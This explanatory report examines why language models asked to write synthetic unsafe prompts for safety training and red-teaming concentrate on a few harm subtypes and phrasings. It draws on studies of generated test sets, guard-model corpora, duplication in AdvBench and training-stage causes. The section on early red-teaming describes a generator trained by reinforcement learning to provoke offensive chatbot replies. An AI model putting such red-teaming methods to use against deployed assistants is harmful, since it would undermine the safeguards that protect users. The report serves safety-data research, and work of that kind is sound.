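# Mode collapse inside broad harm categories when language models write safety prompts

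## What are synthetic safety prompts, and what is mode collapse inside a harm category?

Synthetic safety prompts are unsafe requests that a developer has a language model write in order to train or test a safety system. The developer starts from a safety policy that sorts misuse into broad harm categories, such as fraud, weapons or cybercrime, and has the model (the generator) write hundreds or thousands of requests for each category. Each category contains many subtypes of misuse. Fraud, for example, includes invoice fraud and market manipulation. Within-category mode collapse occurs when the prompts generated for a category concentrate on a few of its many subtypes and use only a few phrasings.

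### Why developers need unsafe requests in bulk

Developers teach an assistant when to refuse by training it on requests it should turn down and harmless ones it should answer. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on both kinds of query to improve the boundary between them. Han, Lee and colleagues at Korea Telecom (*SURE*, 2026) assembled 17,278 prompts for this kind of training. They collected about 35,600 answers to them, scored the answers for safety, and trained three models to prefer the safer ones.

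Guard models, which are separate classifiers that label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, need even more prompts. An application can use the label to block a request before it reaches the assistant. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on one such classifier, describes a corpus of about 1.26 million prompts, of which 440,545 are harmful. The rest are harmless, and many are deliberately similar to the harmful ones in topic and vocabulary, because a guard model has to allow harmless requests on those topics, such as a journalist's question about fraud.

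Developers also use unsafe requests as tests. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), Anthropic describes sending the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and counting the answers that did not help with the harm. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Singapore government agency's pilot, which tested two chatbots with 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder variants of them.

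People can write such prompts, as crowdworkers did for *SURE*, but the work is slow and expensive. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) used one model to write test questions for another because the cost of human annotation limits both the number and the diversity of tests. The hope of more variety was therefore one of the early reasons for using generators. *SAGE* (2025) adds that manual testing exposes the writers to harmful content, and that this burden falls most heavily on people from marginalised communities, whose experience makes them good at recognising it. Real examples are also hard to collect because they are "scarce and ethically fraught to source" (*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, 2026).

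Public test sets also rarely follow an organisation's own list of risks, as Goh and colleagues point out, and a model may already have been trained on them. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), which describes a guard model for the games platform Roblox, argues that borrowing prompts from existing datasets limits their diversity. The guard model's developers instead gave the platform's policy document to a prompt generator. Newer risks may have hardly any labelled data. For *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which covers conversational risk factors for psychological harm, researchers generated 700 single-message probes and 300 longer scenarios per factor from a written specification.

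### The basic pipeline

In the simplest version, the developer lists the harm categories, usually with a short definition of each. The developer then writes one instruction per category, which amounts to "write a batch of varied requests that violate this part of the policy". A script sends each instruction to the generator repeatedly. A filter removes unusable output, and the remaining prompts, each labeled with its category, make up the dataset.

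Each call to the generator returns only a small batch of prompts, so a large dataset takes many calls. In the pipeline of *BELLS-O* (2026), a study of systems that supervise language models, a batch is 15 prompts. At that size, a developer who wants 5,000 prompts about fraud has to make at least 334 calls, and more if the filter removes any prompts. In the basic pipeline, every call sends the same request and is independent of the others. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (Lingo and Chhajer, 2026) describes each call as beginning with a blank context window, meaning that the generator has no access to what earlier calls returned.

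Published pipelines follow this outline with additions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), on guard models built at Anthropic, starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of restricted and permitted kinds of content. A generator without refusal training writes queries across the list, another model removes any refusals, and the researchers train classifiers on the result. When a new threat appears, they can respond quickly by editing the list and generating again. *AprielGuard* (2025), on a guard model from the software company ServiceNow, adds a check that discards a new record if it is too similar to an existing one in meaning or wording. The *BELLS-O* pipeline adds a first stage in which a planning model groups handwritten prompts by subtype and writes five examples that span the range.

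The usual filters check whether a single prompt is a refusal and whether it repeats an earlier one. A prompt can pass both checks and still be the four-hundredth about the same kind of fraud, because nothing in the basic pipeline compares the whole set with the range of frauds that exist.

### Three levels of collapse

*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides its "Fraud & Deception" category into six subtypes: financial scams, phishing, document forgery, market manipulation, academic dishonesty and spam. As a running example, suppose a developer has asked a generator for 1,000 fraud prompts and is now reading them.

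The set may contain few subtypes. For example, 900 of the prompts might be about phishing or financial scams, a handful about forged documents, and none about market manipulation.

It may also contain few scenarios within a subtype. Phishing can involve a fake delivery notice, a payroll message or a call from someone posing as a technician, but nearly every phishing prompt in this set involves a fake bank email. Counting prompts by subtype would not reveal this, because these prompts are all correctly labelled as phishing.

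Finally, the prompts may share a few sentence patterns. For example, they may all be complete, polite sentences of about the same length, most of them opening with the same verb. Real users also write fragments, make spelling mistakes and paste in half a page of background. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes the typical synthetic prompt as "grammatically uniform, overly explicit, and stylistically unlike real traffic". Similar repetition appears in poetry written by models. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) prints two haiku on incarceration by models from different developers, one beginning "Cold stone walls confine" and the other "Cold steel walls confine".

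A technique can increase variety at one of these levels but not another. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, translate and paraphrase their generated data, which changes the form of the prompts but keeps their meaning. This adds sentence patterns but no new subtypes, since a prompt about invoice fraud is still about invoice fraud in French. Conversely, a script that fills the blank in a fixed sentence with each subtype in turn varies the topic but not the phrasing.

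None of this shows in the totals per category, which a developer can make exactly equal by adjusting the number of calls for each one. Anthropic did so in an experimental test set for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), which has 5,000 violating and 5,000 harmless prompts in each of 14 policy areas. The set contains 140,000 prompts, compared with 6,000 in the handwritten set behind Anthropic's standard tests. Equal totals guarantee balance between the areas, but the 5,000 violating prompts in an area could be spread evenly across subtypes or all belong to one, because in the basic pipeline that mix depends on what the generator returns. *HaloGuard 1.0* bases its design on the premise that "a coarse instruction collapses to a few prototypical modes". Explaining this collapse involves the generator's training as well as the instruction and the missing record of earlier calls.

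The term "mode collapse" comes from image generators, some of which produced only a few kinds of picture even when their training images were varied. It differs from "model collapse", which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the disappearance of diversity when developers train successive generations of models on the output of earlier ones.

Writers on language models use "mode collapse" in different ways. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), a study of repetitive stories, defines it as a fault that arises in training, when a generative model overfits to a small set of samples. Matthews and Hamilton apply the phrase to output that looks varied to each user but is repetitive in bulk. Lingo and Chhajer use a narrower term, "cross-batch mode collapse", for the loss of variety over many calls without access to earlier output, and they explicitly distinguish it from model collapse.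 Within-category mode collapse, as defined here, describes a set of prompts and applies whatever the cause.

### Comparing prompts by meaning

A developer can read 1,000 prompts but can't realistically read 100,000. Counting shared words is a poor substitute for reading, because two prompts can make the same request in different words. Lingo and Chhajer give the harmless example of "smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel", which describe the same product but share no words.

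The usual solution is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. A separate model computes the list, and its training has arranged things so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow from a common starting point. Real embeddings are long (those of Lingo and Chhajer have 1,536 numbers), but two numbers are enough to show the idea. Take three fraud prompts with made-up embeddings:

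- Prompt A, a request for a fake email from a bank: (4, 1)
- Prompt B, a request for a false message from a lender, in quite different words: (3, 1)
- Prompt C, a request for a forged diploma: (1, 4)

Cosine similarity is a score of how closely two arrows point the same way. To compute it, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

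For A and B this gives 13 / (√17 × √10), or about 0.997, where a score of 1 would mean exactly the same direction. The score is 8 / 17, or about 0.47, for A and C, and about 0.54 for B and C. The two phishing prompts are therefore closer to each other than either is to the forgery prompt, and the calculation doesn't use the words themselves at this stage.

A developer can choose a similarity threshold and treat any prompt that scores above it against an earlier one as a near-duplicate. Lingo and Chhajer use a threshold of 0.85, and *AprielGuard* uses 0.7. Either threshold would remove B and keep C, but a prompt with a similarity of 0.8 would be a near-duplicate only under the lower one. The two projects also compute their embeddings with different models, so the same score may not reflect the same degree of similarity.

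Clustering uses the same distances to sort a whole collection into groups of embeddings that lie close together, here A and B in one group and C by itself. On a large dataset, the developer can then read a few prompts from each group, name the group, and see if one group holds half the data. The groups may not match the subtypes, because the algorithm has no access to the safety policy. It may split phishing into emails and text messages, or put unrelated frauds together because the prompts have the same style.

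### Diversity and coverage

Diversity is how much the prompts in a dataset differ from one another, and embeddings are good for measuring it. Coverage is the share of a category's known subtypes that appear in the dataset. A dataset can do well on one and badly on the other, though people often use the two words interchangeably. The example sets below are invented, and their coverage is the share of Ma and colleagues' six fraud subtypes that they include.

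| 600 fraud prompts | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 300 on phishing and 300 on financial scams, with many scenarios and writing styles | 2 of 6 (33%) | High |
| 100 on each subtype, all from one sentence template | 6 of 6 (100%) | Low in scenario and phrasing |
| 595 on phishing, nearly all alike, and 1 on each other subtype | 6 of 6 (100%) | Low |

The top set can get a high diversity score even though it has no prompts on four of the six subtypes. The bottom set shows a weakness of coverage, which measures only whether each subtype is present, so one prompt counts as much as 595. Researchers therefore also use measures that account for each subtype's share of the prompts.

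Unlike diversity, coverage also requires somebody to supply a list of subtypes. Ma and colleagues list six for fraud. *HaloGuard 1.0* divides 29 harmful policies, one of which is "fraud and social engineering", into 2,416 subcategories, or about 83 per policy on average (some of these describe related but legitimate uses). A dataset that covers the short list completely might cover only a small part of the long one. Which list is right depends partly on its purpose. *HaloGuard 1.0* argues for a long list because the range of misuse the generator covers can be controlled only as finely as the list divides it. Goh and colleagues warn against detail for its own sake and would separate two risks only where this supports a different response to them. Any list also contains only the subtypes its makers knew about, so the count misses any kind of fraud that appeared after the list was made.

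A good dataset also doesn't have to be even. Goh and colleagues allow unequal numbers across risks because some are more common or more severe in reality. The same reasoning would apply to subtypes, so a test set for a bank's chatbot could sensibly contain more phishing than academic dishonesty. But there the developer has chosen the proportions for a reason, whereas nobody chooses them in the basic pipeline, and the kinds of fraud the generator produces most often may not be the ones the bank's customers encounter.

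## How narrow are the prompts that generators return?

The largest set of measurements comes from Ma and colleagues. They had 23 language models from 13 families write unsafe test cases for *HarmProfile*, which divides misuse into 15 categories and 57 subcategories. Every model wrote for one subcategory from each category, and nine also wrote for all 57. Including some longer runs, the models wrote more than 80,000 test cases.

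Each test case contains a request, a safe answer and an unsafe answer, so the reported variety describes the whole test case. The prompts alone might be more varied or less.

The set-up also differed from the basic pipeline in giving each model the name of a subcategory, such as phishing, instead of only "fraud". The results therefore concern topics within a subtype, and don't show how many of the six fraud subtypes a model would reach from the word "fraud" alone. To limit repetition, the researchers let the model read a log of what earlier rounds had covered, barred it from reusing topic labels, and reminded it to change the subject whenever new items came too close to old ones. Independent calls have no such help, so they would probably run out of topics sooner.

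### New topics run out

Ma and colleagues chose the subcategory "protected-attribute hate" for their longest run. It covers hostility towards people because of their race, religion, disability and similar traits. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote more than 5,000 test cases. They then counted the topics with BERTopic, which clusters texts by their embeddings and treats each cluster as a topic.

New topics appeared quickly in the early rounds and had nearly stopped appearing by about 3,000 items. After that, the model mostly recombined themes it had already used, so roughly the last 2,000 items didn't make the dataset much broader. The topic labels kept changing because a rule prohibited repeats, so a new label evidently doesn't guarantee a new topic.

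Grok-4.1-Fast and GLM-5.1, models from two other developers, showed the same plateau, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. But the published result covers only one subcategory. Hate has an unusually long list of possible targets. A subcategory with fewer natural divisions might level off earlier, so 3,000 shouldn't serve as a general rule for how many prompts to generate.

Ma and colleagues also pooled the topics found by all 23 models and checked how much of the pool each model had reached. No model covered more than half. The models' topics only partly overlapped, so a developer who combines several generators should reach more topics than any one of them alone. But the gain may be smaller than the number of companies behind the models suggests. Strong models from separate companies, including DeepSeek, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-2.6, scored between 0.50 and 0.66 against one another on MAUVE,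 which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the distributions of two collections of text match.

An appendix to the same paper gives higher numbers than the "no more than half" result. In the run with nine models and all 57 subcategories, average topic coverage ranged from 34.8% to 72.9%, and six of the nine models were above 50%. The paper doesn't reconcile the two results, but the difference may come from the size of the pool of topics that all the models find together. For example, a model that reaches 90 topics would cover 45% of a pool of 200 found by 23 models, but 69% of a pool of 130 found by nine.

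Both percentages also leave out any topic that no model wrote about, because they compare each model with other models and not with an independent list. A model's coverage of a whole subcategory could therefore be lower than either figure.

### The model could write about the missing topics

A plateau could mean that the model can't cover any more topics within the subject, or that it can but doesn't produce them unprompted. To find out which, Ma and colleagues asked a different model, GPT-5.5, for 100 topics that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had not covered. These included hostility towards Welsh speakers, stateless people, burn survivors and adults with dyslexia. They then gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash each topic by name, and it wrote a valid test case for all 100.

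They conclude that the plateau marks the limit of what the model covers on its own, and that its knowledge extends further. This is fairly good news for developers, because a better list of topics may be enough to fill the gap. If the model lacked the knowledge, developers would need a different generator or human writers.

The perfect score shows that the model can write on each topic when told to, but not that the 100 prompts differ in much besides the group they name. The paper's listed checks for a valid item mostly concern its form, such as whether every field has content, whether the unsafe answer reaches a minimum length and whether the label is new. The model could pass them by inserting a new group into an old request.

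It's also unclear how far the result extends beyond hate. A new topic in hate is often just another group of people, and a capable model can write about almost any group it is given. A new subtype of fraud may involve a scheme with its own documents, roles and vocabulary, and naming the scheme might not be enough if the model knows little about how it works.

### Evidence that generators are not so narrow

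In the same study, however, Ma and colleagues gave each model a diversity score between 0 and 1, and most scored between 0.50 and 0.72. The researchers take this as a sign that the models draw on a broad range of scenarios rather than just filling in a few templates.

The score is hard to interpret on its own. It averages three quantities: how much the wording varies, how far each item lies in meaning from its nearest neighbours, and what share of the pooled topics the model reached. Before averaging, the researchers rescaled each quantity across all combinations of model and category:

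rescaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

On each quantity, the narrowest result scores 0 and the broadest scores 1. If all 23 models were narrow, the least narrow would still score high. A score of 0.6 therefore measures how broad a model is relative to the others, but not whether the whole group is narrow.

The counts by theme are more persuasive. For financial scams, the paper lists 1,875 test cases, pooled across models, under eight themes. The largest is investment and trading fraud, with 432 items (23%), and the smallest is employment and recruitment fraud, with 102 (about 5%). A theme that includes invoice fraud and the impersonation of businesses has 173. The distribution is uneven, but much more varied than a dataset in which nearly every prompt involves the same fake bank email. However, pooling may make the individual models look more varied than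 they are, since two generators that concentrate on different themes cover more together than either does alone. The measures against repetition would also have increased the variety.

Prompts can also vary in wording but cover few topics, so a developer who checks only the wording can overrate a generator. In the nine-model run, GPT-5.4-Nano had the second-highest score for varied wording (0.797) but the second-lowest topic coverage (39.8%).

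Stronger models tended to write more diverse prompts. Across models, diversity had a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.018) with ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Ratings therefore account statistically for about 30% of the variation in diversity. The Qwen 3.5 family shows a similar tendency.

| Qwen 3.5 model | Total parameters | Parameters in use at a time | Diversity |
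|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 0.38 |
| 9B | 9 billion | 9 billion | 0.44 |
| 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 0.55 |
| 35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 0.50 |
| 122B-A10B | 122 billion | 10 billion | 0.60 |

Ma and colleagues suggest that a model's total size may determine the breadth of its topics. But the 35-billion-parameter model scores below the 27-billion one, and five models are too few to separate the effect of total size from that of the number of parameters in use.

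The newest of the 23 models came out in May 2026, so today's strongest generators may do better if the trend has continued. But a better model can still plateau. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked second for diversity among the nine models in the larger run, yet it ran short of new hate topics after about 3,000 items.

### Early history: one word in 78% of the questions

Researchers had seen a generator collapse years before *HarmProfile*. In 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* described an experiment in which Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, wrote questions meant to draw offensive replies from a chatbot. The researchers first sampled 500,000 questions using a one-line instruction and no further training. Only 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply.

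They then trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each offensive reply. A model trained this way can end up repeating whichever question earns the most reward, so the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from how the model wrote before this training, and tried it at three strengths. At the weakest, the questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because asking what someone would do if they were invisible worked well. At the strongest, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those of paid human testers.

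*RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) later reported the same problem in two other prompt generators trained with reinforcement learning. One wrote mostly about hackers and the other about assassins, even though the wording varied.

These cases are weak evidence about the basic pipeline, which doesn't reward the generator for success against a target. In the 2022 experiment, the questions sampled without reinforcement were more varied than those generated with it. The generator was also rewarded for provoking offensive replies of any kind, so the collapse didn't happen within a particular harm category.

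*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* also warns that a biased generator will favour certain subcategories even without a reward, and it recommends producing hundreds of thousands of questions so that rare subcategories turn up too. This works if rare topics keep appearing at a low but steady rate. The plateau in *HarmProfile* suggests that for some generators the rate becomes very low, after which most extra prompts cover topics already in the dataset.

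### Repeated requests in AdvBench

AdvBench, a 2023 test set of 520 harmful instructions, shows that a generator can produce duplicates when nobody controls for repetition. Many later projects have used it to test models or have borrowed from it. According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the researchers wrote 50 instructions by hand. In each call, they showed five of these, chosen at random, to a model without refusal training and asked it for ten more.

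Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, compared every pair of instructions in AdvBench. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the instructions were near-identical to at least one other. At 0.99, where only almost exact copies remain, over 11% still had a match.

At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the instructions were unique. There is no agreed cutoff for too much similarity, so Golchin and Wetter ran the same test on an equally large sample from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and found that nearly 94% were unique. This comparison is lenient because mathematics problems don't need to be especially varied.

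AdvBench contains more than 57 different requests, although only 11% of its instructions count as unique. The method counts an instruction as duplicated if it has even one close match, so a group of ten similar instructions adds ten duplicates and no unique items, even though it contains one distinct request. The number of distinct requests is the number of unique items plus the number of groups of similar instructions.

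Harmful requests may resemble each other partly because they share a vocabulary. HarmBench, another widely used safety test set, which Ma and colleagues classify as not automatically generated, gives some idea of how much this matters. At the 0.85 threshold, Golchin and Wetter found that 16% of its items were duplicates, compared with 3.5% in a mathematics sample of the same size. The figure for AdvBench was roughly 89%, but the two safety sets differ in other ways too, so the gap can't be credited entirely to the use of a generator.

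*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reports that 24 of the 520 instructions in AdvBench contain the word "bomb", and many of these are nearly the same request. In the researchers' own test set, seven of 783 instructions contain the word. The paper also notes that AdvBench lacks requests about biological weapons. For someone testing a weapons policy, this is a clear case of within-category collapse, because AdvBench repeats one subtype many times and omits a more dangerous one.

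It is unclear how much of this comes from the generator. Every call included five handwritten examples, so the model may have copied narrowness already present in the 50 originals. It was also an open model from 2023, and the results for Qwen 3.5 suggest that weaker models produce less diverse outputs. AdvBench is good evidence that a generated dataset can become very repetitive, but it is a poor guide to how repetitive a current generator's prompts would be.

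Later test sets tried to avoid the problem. *JailbreakBench* (2024) has only 100 harmful behaviours, 18 of them from AdvBench, and requires each to be unique, "in contrast to several existing datasets". *SORRY-Bench* (2024) sorts the contents of ten earlier datasets into 44 categories and finds too many prompts about fraud and system intrusion, and too few about self-harm and animal-related crime. After its researchers filtered the prompts and removed duplicates, many categories had too few left, so they wrote new ones to reach ten per category. The comparison shows imbalance between categories and wasn't designed to detect missing subtypes within one.

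### Did an earlier generator collapse?

Researchers sometimes criticize a rival method by claiming that it has mode collapse. In *AART*, Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023) described a Google Research pipeline that has a model list harmful activities, text formats and regions of the world, and then combine items from the lists into prompts. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote in *SAGE-RT* that this method "suffers from mode collapse" and that its prompts reuse the same text format or begin with the same phrase.

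Kumar and colleagues don't support this claim with a count. They plot prompt clusters and report a score based on repeated word sequences, but only for their own dataset. Without the same measurements for AART, readers can't tell whether the newer method produces more varied prompts, or by how much.

Radharapu and colleagues provide rare data on the variety of prompts within one broad category. They examined their own demonstration set of 3,269 prompts, all written for a single policy on dangerous or harmful activities. The five most frequent activities were hate crimes, fraud, violence, murder and cockfighting, which together made up 31.6% of the activity mentions that a keyword search found. The top five regions made up a larger share, 53.4% of regional mentions, and included Micronesia alongside Europe, Africa and Asia.

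Few developers would choose these proportions, which put cockfighting in the top five. Still, more than two thirds of the mentions went to other activities, so the distribution is uneven but hardly collapsed. The format counts also fit poorly with the criticism in *SAGE-RT*. How-to guides, the format that Radharapu and colleagues singled out as too common, made up 5% of the prompts, and another 13 formats appeared only once each. The published counts don't address the remaining charge, about opening phrases.

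Keyword searches are crude, as Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a request to "write a poem" doesn't match the keyword "poems". When they read a sample of 120 prompts, they found that 99.2% referred to the intended activity, a much higher share than the search had found.

*AART* also adapts the method of *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* to the same policy and compares the results. AART's prompts had about 38 keyword matches for harmful activities per 100 prompts, against 21 for the adapted method, and their lengths varied much more. AART's prompts therefore name the intended activities more often, but the match count is weak evidence of how evenly either set covers them, because 100 prompts about the same activity would also produce many matches.

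### What people who build datasets report

Practitioners describe the same problem from experience. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets for testing language models. Four of them warned that a dataset can have broad coverage and still be redundant, because many of its prompts may differ by only a few words. This was their judgement, and the interviewers didn't check it against any dataset. Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews provide little evidence about the private datasets of large AI companies.

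*HaloGuard 1.0* assumes that a coarse instruction yields only a few typical cases, so that the bare word "fraud" would bring back only a few kinds of fraud. Here too, the support in these works is mainly the word of people who build such datasets, although this is the claim that matters most to a developer who supplies only a category name. *HarmProfile* and AART don't test it directly, because *HarmProfile*'s models received the subcategories by name and AART's model worked from a list of activities. Within harm categories, these two projects measured the plateau in hate topics, the incomplete coverage of pooled topics and the uneven mix of dangerous activities. Golchin and Wetter measured duplication across AdvBench as a whole, without dividing it by category.

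## Why do generators return to the same few subtypes?

Some subtypes are much more common than others in the text a generator learns from. Post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, tends to make the common ones more dominant. The basic pipeline then samples from this mix thousands of times with no record of earlier calls. Researchers have mostly studied the causes of repetitive output in stories, poems, product ideas and survey answers, so applying their findings to safety prompts takes some inference.

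### Some subtypes are more common in training text

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. There are probably far more web pages about phishing than about invoice fraud, so even a model that matched its training text perfectly would write about phishing more often. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) identifies gaps and biases in the collected data as the initial cause of lost diversity. It adds that generative models generally don't reproduce all the diversity in the data.

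Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) show both effects in *Verbalized Sampling* with a harmless request to name a US state. When they asked directly, models kept returning a few states, such as California and Texas. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a list of states with a probability for each, a technique they also propose as a remedy, the average probabilities came close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text.

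The model had therefore learned roughly how common each state is, but its direct answers were more concentrated than the text. Frequency may explain which answers are most common, but not how much they dominate. The frequency explanation is also plausible for harm categories, but the evidence is indirect because counting types of fraud would mean classifying web pages by scheme, not just counting a word like "Texas".

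A model can be capable of writing about a subtype even if it rarely does so without being given the topic. For example, when researchers named the 100 hate topics that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had missed, it could write about all of them.

### Raters prefer familiar text

Many developers train their models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers with a high predicted reward. A penalty limits how far the language model can move from the base model, the model before this training.

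Zhang and colleagues argue that raters favour familiar text even when it is no better than the alternative. They call this typicality bias and add it to the reward as a separate term (a noise term, left out here, cancels later):

reward = true quality + α × log(base probability)

The base probability is the probability that the base model gives to an answer, and it serves as a measure of how typical the answer is. The weight α is the strength of the bias. A standard result gives the best possible model under a penalty of strength β, where ∝ means "proportional to":

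trained probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

Substituting the first formula into the second turns the typicality term into an extra power of the base probability:

trained probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is above 0, γ is above 1. The last factor is the same for all answers of equal quality, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities, making common answers more common and rare ones rarer. A request for "a prompt about fraud" has many equally good answers, so the bias can have a large effect on which one the model gives.

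Suppose a base model chooses among five fraud subtypes with the invented probabilities below, and α equals β, so γ is 2. Each probability is then squared and divided by the sum of the squares, 0.275.

| Subtype | Base probability | Squared | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.58 |
| Financial scams | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.23 |
| Document forgery | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.15 |
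| Academic dishonesty | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.04 |
| Market manipulation | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

Market manipulation falls from 1 prompt in 20 to 1 in 110. A set of 1,000 prompts would still contain about nine on the subject, so the set would be very uneven but no subtype would be missing. The loss is much worse for subtypes that start out rare. A sixth subtype with a base probability of 1 in 1,000 would fall to about 1 in 275,000. A developer who generated 5,000 prompts could expect five on that subtype from the base model and almost certainly none from the trained one.

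The example treats each subtype as a single answer, but the formula applies to whole texts, and a subtype contains many possible texts. Two subtypes might each have a base probability of 0.2, one with a single stock phrasing and the other spread evenly over ten phrasings with a probability of 0.02 each. After squaring, the first has a weight of 0.04 and the second has a weight of 0.004 (10 × 0.0004). The two equally common subtypes now differ by a factor of ten, only because one has a standard wording. Narrow phrasing and missing subtypes can therefore have the same cause.

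To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate correctness and helpfulness separately. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance would predict. GPT-4, rather than people, rated the answers in one of the four, UltraFeedback.

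The direction of the effect is well supported, but its cause is less certain. Base models also give higher probabilities to fluent, clearly written text, and raters may have been rewarding clarity. Matching the answers on correctness doesn't rule out this explanation.

The size of the exponent is even more uncertain, because the measured α can't be used directly in the formula. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality as the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the per-token scale corresponds to 0.0057 on the whole-answer scale. If β were 0.1, the exponent would then be about 1.06, which would favor typical answers only slightly, instead of 6.7, which would cause near-total collapse. The exponent of 2 in the example is an illustration, and the true value for any given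 generator is unknown.

### Which training stage loses the variety?

Post-training usually has up to three stages. In supervised tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured diversity after each post-training stage of Olmo 3, a model family whose intermediate versions and training data are public. They sampled 16 answers per question on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code and stories, and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each change as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

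| Olmo 3 version | Supervised tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct go through the same three kinds of training but lose their diversity at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data. In supervised tuning, Think is trained on about 2.3 million answers written by two other models, whereas the examples for Instruct come from a wider range of sources. Instruct starts from the Think model that has already been through supervised tuning, and its own supervised tuning recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that Think had lost. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the number of sources caused the difference.

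Zhang and colleagues found a pattern closer to Instruct's in another model family, Tulu 3. When they asked for poems directly, diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning.

Two papers seem to disagree about whether supervised tuning narrows a model's output. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that a model's output became less diverse as the model fitted its tuning data more closely, and that adding tuning examples made the loss of diversity worse. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, argue that supervised tuning has no built-in tendency to narrow output. They tuned four models, three of which started out too repetitive, on people's survey answers. With enough data, all four came close to the diversity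 of the human answers.

Both results make sense if supervised tuning moves the diversity of a model's output towards that of its training examples. Ordinary assistant data is narrow, so training on more of it narrows the model's output, while survey answers from thousands of people are varied. A developer might therefore widen a generator's output by tuning it on a broad set of real unsafe requests, although such requests are scarce. Skobelev and colleagues distinguish this from preference tuning, where effects such as typicality bias would persist however much data the developer collected.

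Some of the lost diversity had no value, because base models write more wrong and unusable answers, and these also differ from one another. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop in diversity remained on a set of programming tasks and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

The answers often converged in meaning even though their wording stayed varied. For stories, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

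Springer and colleagues also found that diversity rises with model size in base models but falls with size in post-trained ones, in both the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The post-trained result is the opposite of the trend in *HarmProfile*, where bigger and stronger models wrote more varied test cases. One possible reason is that *HarmProfile* told its models to avoid repetition, and stronger models tend to follow such instructions better. Post-training also teaches models to refuse, which can remove some subtypes altogether.

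### A stock story and its training data

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* tries to trace one case of repetition back to particular documents. The study collected 20,000 stories from four models from different developers, using five versions of the same plain request. Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one word from a set of 11, more than half contained a lighthouse, and over a quarter had a character called Elias.

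They then searched the training data of Olmo 3, one of the four models. The name Elias appeared about 4 times per million words in pretraining fiction and about 53 in post-training fiction, but 2,428 in the generated stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% in supervised tuning to 8.0% in preference tuning and 10.9% in reinforcement learning.

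The name's frequency in the training text can't by itself explain these numbers, since the name appears about 46 times as often in the generated stories as in even the post-training fiction. If the same holds for fraud, the subtype a generator produces most often need not be the most common one in its training text. A small number of examples in the later stages of training could have made it dominant.

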